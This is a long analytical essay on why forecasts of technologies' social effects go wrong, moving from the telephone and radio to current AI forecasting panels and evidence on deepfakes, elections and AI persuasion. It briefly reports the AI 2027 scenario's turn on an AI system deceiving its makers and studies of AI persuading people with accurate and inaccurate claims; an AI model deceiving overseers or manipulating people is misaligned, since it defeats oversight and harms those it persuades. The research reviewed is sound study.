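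Governments can sometimes control a technology after it is established. Congress cut the number of radio stations after 1927, and an antitrust suit broke up AT&T a century after the telephone arrived. The AT&T case was costly and slow, which is all Collingridge had said about late changes.

In the 1980s and 1990s, Dutch researchers including Arie Rip and Johan Schot developed constructive technology assessment as a reply to Collingridge. Assessors bring users, critics and regulators together with designers while the design can still change, and repeat the exercise as the technology develops, rather than forecasting effects and then deciding whether to allow the technology. People learn about the effects while they alter the technology, so there is no single moment at which it is too early or too late.

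Such meetings might well have helped the telephone industry. A few farmers' wives could have told Bell's managers in 1885 what people would use the telephone for. It is less clear that the meetings would have revealed effects that depend on very large numbers of users. Engineers write internet standards in a similar way. Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, admired that process because anyone could join the working groups and the groups tested their proposals on the live network. Yet the email standard that engineers wrote this way in 1982 let senders put any address in the "from" line. That did little harm while most users were colleagues, but swindlers exploited it once millions of strangers joined, and engineers have been patching it ever since.

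Constructive assessment also leaves the final decision to whoever pays for the technology. Its supporters can cite many well-described workshops, but holding a workshop doesn't prove that a technology turned out better because of it.

### Standards that move

The explanations so far assume that the forecaster can tell a good effect from a bad one. The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra questions this in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013). He argues that new technologies can unsettle the moral norms people need to decide whether those technologies are desirable. A forecaster may predict the effects correctly and still misjudge them, because people will care about different things by the time the effects occur.

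Telephone managers made this mistake. One counted sociable calls accurately but dismissed them as "idle gossip." His successors promoted those calls as the main reason to own a telephone.

John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra sorted the ways technology changes morality into three groups, according to whether it alters the decisions people face, their relations with each other or how they perceive a situation. The mobile phone did at least the first two. People with only a wired telephone couldn't be reached when they were out and needed no excuse, but people with a mobile have to choose not to answer and may have to explain why. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that technologies often change morality through new concepts, such as "brain death", which doctors needed once machines could keep a body breathing. This is a serious problem for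 forecasters, because nobody in 1950 could have been asked how soon hospitals would accept brain death when the idea did not yet exist.

One response is to write stories about how a moral argument might go. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009), Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink set out a method. They first describe people's existing moral habits in the area, then introduce the technology with the promises its makers would probably offer. Next they work through arguments that recur in disputes about new technology, concerning consequences, rights, fairness and the good life, and ask what each side would say. Finally, they imagine how the dispute might end. They recommend writing several versions, since the aim is to exercise the moral imagination, not to predict.

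Their example was a pill that lets people eat as much as they like without gaining weight. In the argument they imagined, the makers promise to end obesity and say the price will fall until everyone can afford it. Some critics complain that the pill makes willpower unnecessary and turns a healthy body into something to buy. Others say that only the rich will get it, that it will distract governments from unhealthy surroundings, and that it will make people dependent on permanent medication rather than healthy.

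Twelve years later, in 2021, American regulators approved semaglutide, a drug of roughly this kind, for weight loss. Much of the imagined argument followed. People accused users of cheating, and the list price in the United States exceeded $1,300 a month. The critics had a good point about permanent medication, since patients in one trial who stopped taking the drug regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year. The objection that the pill would encourage empty hedonism hardly fits a drug that makes people want less food. No one in the imagined dispute complained of a shortage, but from 2022 people with diabetes struggled to get semaglutide because so many others were taking it to lose weight.

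That is a respectable result for a method that came with no promise of accuracy, but it is weak evidence that the method works. The list of arguments includes the standard objections to any new medicine and the standard replies, so almost any later dispute would match some of it. Forecasting which side will win is harder. *Obesity in 2020*, a set of scenarios from the same line of research, describes three rival views, that obesity is the responsibility of the obese person, the state or the physician. The new drugs have strengthened the case for the physician, and it would have been impressive to forecast that result rather than list it as one of three.

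Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink do offer one rule about outcomes. Broad principles such as autonomy change slowly, a profession's ways of applying them change faster, and particular rulings change fastest of all. The history of the telephone fits this rule. White's ban on telephoned dinner invitations soon disappeared, while the principle behind it, that people should consider each other's convenience, is still in use. They admit exceptions. Ideas about homosexuality and men's authority over women were ancient and widely held, but changed a great deal within a few decades.

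A proper test of the scenario method would compare its scenarios with what happened and with forecasts made in other ways. 4TU.Ethics' *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies* describes a plan for something close to the first comparison, matching historical cases in three areas of medicine with speculation about related new technologies. No published study seems to have made the second comparison.

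### Unforeseeable, or obvious only afterwards

Dewar, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thought the search for better prediction methods was largely futile. He compared networked computers with the printing press, drawing on the work of the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein. Erasmus wanted a cleaner text of the Bible, and Copernicus wanted to correct an astronomical text and help reform the calendar. Printing helped turn the first project into the Reformation and the second into the Scientific Revolution, and the outlines of the change were not visible for a century. Dewar concluded that unintended consequences "beyond our cause-and-effect reasoning abilities" would also dominate the age of networks.

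Dewar's own examples, though, suggest that people can foresee uses that a technology's designers didn't intend. He notes that the engineers who built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, meant it for sharing computers, but that by its second year its users had made it mainly a mail service. He also records that Paul Baran, who designed a key part of the system to survive a nuclear attack, saw early on that it could lead to a large civilian network. In a 1968 article on the computer as a means of communication, published a year before the first machine was connected, J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both directed the government office that paid for the project, predicted online communities based on shared interests.

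Dewar also forecast, in what he called a very conservative picture, that half of American households would own a computer in 2010 and 30 percent would be connected to the network. The actual figures were about 77 and 71 percent. Following John Perry Barlow, he thought copyright would not work on networks, and he advised governments to regulate the internet as little as possible because countries that had restricted the printing press fell behind. This advice rests on a large causal claim about institutions. If the consequences of networks lie beyond our reasoning, nobody can know that regulating them would be worse than leaving them alone. Dewar's suggestion of small experiments follows much better from his premises. Dewar and Ang's later essay, *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, puts the point more modestly, as a matter of making policy under serious uncertainty.

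In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper made the stricter argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because history depends on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. This rules out forecasting what a society will look like after inventions that no one has yet imagined. It doesn't apply to Simon, Baker or the Office of Technology Assessment, who reasoned about existing techniques and lasting facts such as the length of a day.

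A sceptic could argue instead that there is little to explain, because hindsight makes the misses look more avoidable than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who had been told how the war ended rated that outcome more likely than those who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Someone who knows that people came to use the telephone to chat will likewise think its makers should have seen it coming.

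The way writers choose examples makes this worse. They pick an effect because it is surprising and then report that few people expected it, which is almost true by definition. Effects that everyone expected, such as faster business, no longer seem worth mentioning. Writers' verdicts also become outdated quickly, as Book and Frontani's did on AOL. Forecasts of devices probably also look better in hindsight than they were, because people remember the 1953 forecast of a pocket telephone and forget the forecasts of nuclear explosives for mining.

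Hindsight can explain much of the forecasters' reputation, but not Wise's count, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of surprising effects. Predictions of effects still did worse in that count, though perhaps not by much.

### Explanations against cases

Most of the cases fit more than one explanation. The table gives one that each explanation handles well and one that it doesn't.

| Explanation | A case it fits | A case it does not fit |
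| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters hold society fixed | White on dinner invitations by telephone | The experts of 2004, who expected the internet to transform education |
| They expect total revolution or a technical fix | Carty on the end of war | Telephone managers, who expected to keep their authority |
| Effects lie many uncertain steps from the device | The 1982 videotex team on the two-party system | Sociable telephone calls, one step away |
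| Forecasters have something to sell | Futurists of the 1990s on unequal access to the internet | Hettinger, who admired commercial radio and saw its use for propaganda |
| Nobody scores the forecasts | Forecasts of change in schools, repeated in 2004 with a later date | Telephone companies, which had forty years of evidence |
| Forecasts alter what they predict | Possibly the 1982 warnings about household data | Carty's world peace, on which nobody acted |
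| Effects are unknowable early and fixed later | American radio advertising by 1934 | Hoover's warning about the same advertising in 1922 |
| Moral standards shift | "Idle gossip", later the telephone's main attraction | Carty again, since people wanted peace in 1920 and want it now |
| Effects are unforeseeable | Grain futures, which nobody is known to have expected from the telegraph | Licklider and Taylor on online communities |
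| The misses are an artefact of hindsight | Book and Frontani on the power of AOL | Wise's count of predictions from 1890 to 1940 |

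## What current AI forecasts ask, and what they leave out

Unlike John Carty and the futurists of the 1990s, AI forecasters can ask hundreds of people what will happen by a given date, repeat the questions a year later and score the answers. This helps them forecast changes in norms and institutions only if their questions cover those changes.

The most systematic effort to forecast AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, began it in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. A group of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and a sample of the American public answer the same questions. Respondents usually give low, middle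 and high estimates and explain their reasoning in writing. The panel had completed ten waves of questions by July 2026.

### The panel's questions

The table sorts 39 questions, 38 of them from the institute's accounts of seven waves and one from Wave 5. It leaves out most questions from Waves 5 to 7, which covered security and geopolitics, the economy, and robotics. The security wave probably had more questions about governments, so the true share of questions on institutions may be somewhat higher.

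| Subject | Kind of forecast | What the questions cover | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Product | Scores in advanced mathematics and hard programming; a Millennium Prize Problem; cognitive limitations; length of software tasks; beating superforecasters; slow, moderate or rapid progress; date of rapid progress; date of human-level AI; what will help or block it | 10 |
| Economy | Product and effect | Private investment; white-collar jobs; junior hiring; electricity use; data centres; company value per employee; tiny companies worth $10 billion; economic growth; what users would accept to give up chatbots | 9 |
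| Adoption | Channel | Work hours assisted by AI; driverless taxi rides; daily AI companionship; scientific papers using AI; sales of AI-discovered drugs | 5 |
| Harm, health and happiness | Effect | A major accident or attack; a catastrophe caused by AI, or by anything; cybercrime; deaths from three diseases; life expectancy; life satisfaction | 7 |
| People's abilities | Effect | Solving problems; making difficult decisions; thinking creatively; forming relationships | 4 |
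| Overall importance | Effect | AI compared with past technologies; whether it will be good for the United States | 2 |
| Institutions | Effect | Large democracies becoming authoritarian; governments restricting the release of a model | 2 |
| Norms | Effect | None | 0 |
| Trust | Effect | None | 0 |

More than half of LEAP's 39 questions are about effects of some sort, but only two, about one in twenty, concern institutions. In Ogburn and Gilfillan's list of radio's effects, 25 of the 150 entries, or one in six, were about government and politics. The comparison is a little unfair to LEAP, because its organisers need questions that someone can settle later, and an entry like "Nature of campaign costs affected" would not have qualified.

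The need for a measure doesn't explain the lack of questions about norms, though, because LEAP already uses votes of its own panel to settle matters that are hard to measure. For example, it asks when more than half of the panelists will agree that human-level AI exists. The organisers could likewise ask whether most panelists will agree in 2030 that job applicants are expected to disclose AI help.

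LEAP's organisers also have a good method for finding subjects they haven't thought of. In a reply published with *Introducing LEAP*, one of them explained that they had asked respondents to describe AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a question for the next survey wave. The same method would work for social effects, since at least one of the 339 experts has presumably noticed a change in manners at work.

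### Norms inside questions about adoption

Some of the adoption questions depend on a norm that nobody asked the panel to forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, experts forecast the share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. The median forecast was a rise to about 30 percent, from 3 percent in 2022, but the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 15 to 50 percent.

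Some respondents gave low answers because they expected AI to become so ordinary that scientists would no longer mention it in an abstract, just as they don't mention using a computer. Others pointed out that major publishers increasingly require authors to disclose AI use. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much scientists will use AI and still give very different answers, because they disagree about what scientists will be expected to say about it.

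The forecast about companionship has a similar weakness. The median expert expects the share of adults who report using AI daily for companionship, emotional support or similar purposes to rise from 6 percent to 15 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2040. Some of that rise could come from people becoming less embarrassed to admit using AI this way.

### What the panel expects of governments

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, asked about institutions directly. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. But the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India,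 France, Italy and Canada) would join them.

This forecast is more surprising than it looks. If there is a 25 percent chance that two of the eight countries become authoritarian, the average country must have at least a 6 percent chance of doing so, and about 12 percent if the outcomes are independent. The index has four classes, and none of the eight has dropped below the second, "flawed democracy", since the first edition in 2006. To become authoritarian, a country would have to fall past the third class, "hybrid regime". Hungary, the standard European example of democratic decline, was still classed as a flawed democracy in 2024, after 14 years under Viktor Orbán.

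The question therefore doesn't measure most of what people mean by backsliding, and respondents may not have worked out what their answer implied for Canada. They may also share the pessimism of the political scientists in Little's study, who overestimated the probability of bad events for democracy by about a factor of two. Still, even if the correct probability were half of 25 percent, it would be alarming.

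The panel's other institutional question was about what the regulator would do, a kind of question Carty left out. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts gave a 25 percent chance of this by 2028 and 75 percent by 2034.

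The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive didn't count because the question covered only first releases, and both models were already out. Forecasters who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its publication. The directive fitted that argument, but it also made the question look dated.

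The Forecasting Research Institute's separate study of the economy, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), contains a shrewder institutional forecast. In it, 72 percent of economists supported a retraining programme for workers in jobs at high risk of automation, but they gave only a 10 percent chance that the government would adopt it. Karpf complained that futurists leave out how people in power will respond, but these economists took that into account.

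### The meaning of rapid progress

The 25 percent figure applies only if AI progress is rapid. LEAP describes three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance.

But the question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who felt sure that a quarter of the panel would pick "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 25 percent for "rapid" while giving it no chance of winning the vote. Critics objected in posts such as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute changed its wording.

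Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also criticised the choice of scenarios. Respondents had to pick one of the three, although even the slow scenario contained disputed claims. On one reading, it included a household robot that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect until mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no option that matched their view.

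Even with better wording, nobody could score the forecasts for a rapid world if progress turns out to be slow. If progress is rapid, observers will see how many democracies survive, but not how many would have survived had it been slow. The gap between the two forecasts also may not be caused by AI, since a race between great powers could both speed up AI and weaken democracies. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

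### Flat forecasts

The panel's flattest forecast was for happiness. Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the population-weighted average was 5.44 in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that most groups expected it to reach only 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. Yet the same experts thought that with rapid progress, growth in rich countries would rise to 5 percent a year in 2050, more than double the recent rate, and Americans would live ten years longer in 2100 than with slow progress.

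Respondents defended the flat forecast by pointing out that the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and the recent inflation had hardly moved the average. This is a good argument, because the average also held steady while the world economy grew by roughly a third over a decade. There is therefore little reason to expect it to rise sharply when growth speeds up.

A world average can hide large changes within countries, however. India's score fell by about a point between the late 2000s and the late 2010s, while China's rose. A forecaster who watched only the world average would have missed this change in how a great many Indians felt about their lives.

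The panel did more than extend past trends. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2 percent by 2030, when the past trend implied 6.8 percent. Economists gave a combined 61 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress but still forecast economic growth near its usual rate, citing the decades electrification took to raise productivity, the sectors that will still depend on human labour, and the years it takes to build power plants.

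Forecasts of AI progress have been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The report acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), superforecasters thought AI would overtake them at forecasting by 2028, earlier than any other group expected. By November 2026, AI had at least caught up with them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most.

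The question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a prize, combined a forecast about AI with one about an institution. In September 2025 experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. Some of those who gave low answers doubted that current kinds of AI could make the conceptual breakthroughs required. Many also pointed out that the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible to meet however capable AI became.

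Up to about 2030, the flat forecast of life satisfaction seems to reflect knowledge more than habit. Simple methods were hard to beat in the tournament on monthly social measures, and life satisfaction changes unusually slowly. The forecast for 2040 is harder to justify because it applies a decade of data from a world where people did nearly all the work to one where machines may do it better. The experts also have no record to support them at that range. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports that accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage even in the short run, and social change seems to be such a subject.

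### Opinion surveys and official reviews

Opinion surveys cover more social questions than forecasting tournaments do, but usually in a form that can't be scored. LEAP's Wave 8, in spring 2026, included a few such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68 percent of experts and 67 percent of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51 percent of superforecasters. Fifty-eight percent of experts expected AI to make people better at making difficult decisions, compared with 37 percent of the public. These questions are the closest the panel comes to second-level effects. There is no agreed measure of how well people form relationships, so nobody will be able to tell which group was right about that.

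Results like these also depend on who is in the public sample. In LEAP, 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When Pew Research Center asked American adults a similar question in 2024, 17 percent expected a positive effect, compared with 56 percent of the AI experts it surveyed. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had taken part in earlier research and were especially engaged, and weighting by age or income can't fully correct for that.

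Pew also asked about institutions. Its experts were far more hopeful than the public about how AI would affect people's jobs (73 percent against 23 percent). But only 11 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the public expected AI to be good for elections. This agreement is notable because the two groups agreed on little else, although "good for elections", like "meaningful relationships", has no defined measure.

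In Elon University's 2026 canvassing of experts, 82 percent expected AI to play a much larger role, and the results came with a call to put institutions first. That call is an improvement on the futurists of the 1990s, but the 82 percent figure forecasts only adoption. The advice to strengthen courts and schools doesn't include an estimate of what will happen to them if nobody follows it.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence and makes few forecasts of its own. It sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. The report discusses elections mainly as targets for malicious users of AI. It covers threats to voters in much more detail than the ways ordinary use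 of AI might change a court or a newspaper.

### Scenarios

Forecasters can follow an institution through several steps in a scenario, which they can't do with a survey question. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Its two endings diverge when a small committee of officials and company executives decides whether to slow down after signs that an AI system is deceiving its makers. The scenario's most important moment therefore depends on an institution, but the writers invented the committee and didn't try to estimate how likely real governments were to set one up.

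Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compares *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), with events. In 2021 Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, AI agents and the size of training runs. He was wrong to expect a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps with their own technology, and he now thinks he was probably wrong about AI shifting people's political views. *AI 2027* is roughly on track on technical matters, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and they still compete.

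This closely matches the usual verdict on forecasters, although it rests on one reader's choice of claims. Nardo also classes at least one correct forecast about social norms as technology, the forecast that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would control what they said. Kokotajlo thought about politics and culture in detail, but he expected changes that came later than he forecast, were smaller, or did not happen. Telling him to think harder about society would have helped him as little as it would have helped Carty.

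Two 2025 essays focus on institutions but draw opposite conclusions about them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, institutions may drift away from human interests even if no machine seizes power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from their use, and argue that use spreads only as fast as organisations, laws and habits can change, which usually takes decades. Narayanan also co-authored the LEAP paper with Murphy.

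Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can go elsewhere when an institution refuses a new technology. The New York Stock Exchange could ban telephones from its floor in the 1890s because brokers had no better place to trade. The American drug regulator is in a similar position now. Respondents in Wave 2 who expected few sales of AI-discovered drugs pointed out that approval typically takes more than ten years, and a company can't sell to Americans without it. An advertising agency or a newspaper has no such protection if a rival with fewer staff does the work for less. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore be right about industries that compete hard, and Narayanan and Kapoor about those that regulators control, in the same country and the same decade.

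Neither essay gives many dates, but both describe a chain of steps, and the early ones can be checked. Anyone could test them by asking each year which decisions in a tax office or a bank still need a person's signature, and whether anyone reads the file before signing.

### Comparing AI with older technologies

LEAP asks its panelists to place AI on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts who answered both times raised their average forecast for 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06.

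Such a rank indicates how much a technology matters, but not in what ways. Someone in 1890 who correctly ranked electricity as the century's most important technology would have learned nothing from that about refrigerators or night shifts. Analogies with particular media are more useful but easier to get wrong. The businessman who told Lee de Forest that one room would hold the country's radio equipment was thinking of the telegraph, but Budapest's telephone newspaper would have been a better comparison.

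Radio sent messages like the telegraph and carried one voice to many homes at once like the Budapest telephone news service, but unlike either, it needed no wires. Reaching many homes at once led to scheduled programs and advertising. So a person weighing an analogy should name the shared feature and ask whether it caused the effect in the older case.

The economists' comparison of AI with electricity works fairly well for productivity. Factories had to be rebuilt before electric motors paid off, and companies now have to reorganise before AI does. The comparison doesn't help with trust, because motors don't produce information that people must decide whether to believe. James Dewar's comparison with the printing press is weaker than it seems. Print gave thousands of readers identical pages that they could check against each other's, which Eisenstein thought mattered a great deal to science,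 whereas a chatbot gives each reader a different answer. The 1982 videotex team's reasoning about news made for each household is a better guide to the effects of such individual answers.

The history of the telephone is a good guide to how AI may affect companionship and fraud by strangers. But no medium before AI composed the messages it carried, so media history has no close precedent for effects that depend on this, such as doubts about who wrote a letter or whether a recording is real.

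### Trust in courts, as four questions

The claim that AI will erode trust in courts is what Pool would call a type C prediction, a consequence with no use attached. Nobody could grade it as it stands. The *Long list of AI questions* describes the boundary between questions fit for a forecasting tournament and unresolvable ones as fairly arbitrary, and with some work an unresolvable claim can be made fit for a tournament.

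| What it tests | Question | Indicator and baseline | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Will fewer than 30 percent of Americans say they have confidence in their judicial system and courts? | Gallup's world poll: 59 percent in 2020, 35 percent in 2024 | 2029 poll |
| Use | When the defence says that AI made a genuine recording, will the share of mock jurors who accept it fall by at least 10 points? | A repeated experiment; the first round, in 2027, sets the baseline | 2030 round |
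| Institution | Will a federal rule of evidence written for machine-generated evidence be in force? | None in force in 2026; a draft went out for public comment in August 2025 | 1 December 2028 |
| Norm | Will at least three-quarters of American adults say that a judge must disclose AI help in writing a ruling? | A national survey; the first round, in 2027, sets the baseline | 2030 round |

The question about confidence in American courts has the best baseline but reveals the least about AI. Confidence fell 24 points in four years, too fast and too early for AI to be a likely cause. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds that AI is eroding trust, and thinks a result below 30 percent has a 35 percent chance if it is and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. A result below 30 percent would raise her estimate that AI is eroding trust only to 54 percent. The experiment with jurors is far more informative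 because it isolates one way AI could erode trust, but someone has to fund it in 2027 or there will be nothing to compare with in 2030. The fourth question has the same problem because nobody has been counting norms.

Turning the claim into questions loses much of its meaning. The questions cover only American courts, and Gallup's respondents may be thinking of the Supreme Court even if they have only been to traffic court. "Erode" suggests harm, but jurors who have grown warier of recordings may simply have learned something true about them. The four questions would also miss a tenant who never sues because she assumes the landlord will fake the evidence.

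The institutional question is also narrow, like the question about releases. The answer would still be no if state courts adopted their own rules, or if judges excluded doubtful recordings case by case under existing rules. A longer list of routes would help, but within two days the American government found a route that the institute's question had not allowed for.

The meaning of the indicator can also change. Some respondents in the study of economists thought that American GDP might no longer be relevant in a radically altered world. By 2035, people might trust a judge less if no machine had checked the ruling, and a survey on disclosure would then be measuring an outdated concern.

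Organisers can recover some of what is lost in the four questions by keeping the original sentence and having a panel vote in 2030 on whether it came true, as LEAP plans to do for human-level AI. If most of the panel thinks AI has eroded trust in courts but all four answers are no, the organisers asked the wrong questions and can use the panel's written reasons to choose better ones.

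## AI's effects on knowledge and government so far, against earlier forecasts

Nobody can answer the four questions about courts before the end of 2028. But most forecasts about AI and public knowledge written between 2018 and 2024 are already out of date. They show what people expected then, and many of those people would write something different now.

### Fakes and elections

In February 2017 researchers met in Oxford to discuss how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the best-known early forecasts of AI's social harms, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) set out what they expected over roughly the next five years. They forecast propaganda aimed at individual voters, forged video of politicians, and automated accounts that would swamp useful information with noise. Their forecast was about attackers, and they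 deliberately left out what they called second- or third-order effects of AI on society, such as mass unemployment.

A year later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company held back the largest version for nine months, fearing people would use it to write fake news or impersonate others by email. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported minimal evidence of misuse by the time of the full release. They had watched online forums where people discussed misusing the model and found nobody making progress. They thought a public service for producing text at scale would be a substantial threat, but found it hard to say when one would appear. OpenAI began offering such a service to selected customers seven months later.

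They also hoped that the delay had given ordinary readers time to become slightly more suspicious of written text. This was a good forecast about a norm, although nobody has measured whether people now read more warily.

In a prominent forecast from January 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, when almost three billion people were due to vote, and attributed the change in ranking to generative AI. According to IISD, the ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts in universities, business, government and charities. They rated how severe each risk would be, and no later event could prove a rating wrong.

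Researchers who counted AI fakes in the 2024 elections found few. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute found 16 that went viral before the British general election and 11 before the European Parliament and French elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections, though the company had reason to want a low number. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive, including the AI presenters that journalists in Venezuela used to avoid arrest. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

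These counts miss fakes that people share in private messages, and they don't measure how fakes affect votes. The disputed case is Slovakia, where two days before the September 2023 election, a forged recording spread in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to plan to rig the vote. His party lost, but the race had been close in the polls, and no one can now separate the recording's effect from that of everything else that happened in those two days.

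Other famous fakes clearly failed. In January 2024 a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden in phone calls telling New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, which Biden won easily. In October 2025 a fake news bulletin announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from the Irish presidential election, days before she won it with 63 percent of the vote.

Forecasters had reason to lower their estimates of AI misinformation's effects before 2024. In 2020 Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed thousands of Americans a forged video of a politician in an invented scandal. The video convinced many of them, but no more than the same story did as a written headline or an audio clip. In October 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They wrote that people who want false stories already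 have more than they can read, so a larger supply would change little. Their argument follows Herbert Simon's reasoning about scarce attention, which again led to an accurate forecast.

The forecast that AI fakes would swing elections was wrong mainly about the size of the effect. Some forecasts made alongside it were more accurate. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to impersonate people with synthetic speech, and in early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to scammers after a video call with deepfakes of coworkers.

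In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that once people knew video could be faked, politicians could dismiss genuine recordings as forgeries, a benefit they called the "liar's dividend." In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a real photograph of a Kamala Harris rally. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the prediction in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. At the time of the experiments, then, the tactic worked against written reports but not against video, as Chesney and Citron had predicted it would.

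### Persuasion by conversation

In October 2023 Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, which might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He was right about AI's ability to persuade, at least with written arguments.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and it beat 87 people who had come through a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points. All 56 debaters in the study had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose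 the topics, had eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which may have been chance. But the AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words at a time, while a debater wrote 54. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

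Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. In the last experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 payment to a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had worked for seven years. People who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

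Brundage and colleagues expected AI propaganda to work by targeting individuals. The research reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) suggests that AI persuades mostly through facts. One large set of experiments found that messages tailored to the recipient had only a small advantage, but another study found a significant one. The early forecasters may therefore have been right that AI would persuade people but wrong about how it would do so.

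The effect also fades. Five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

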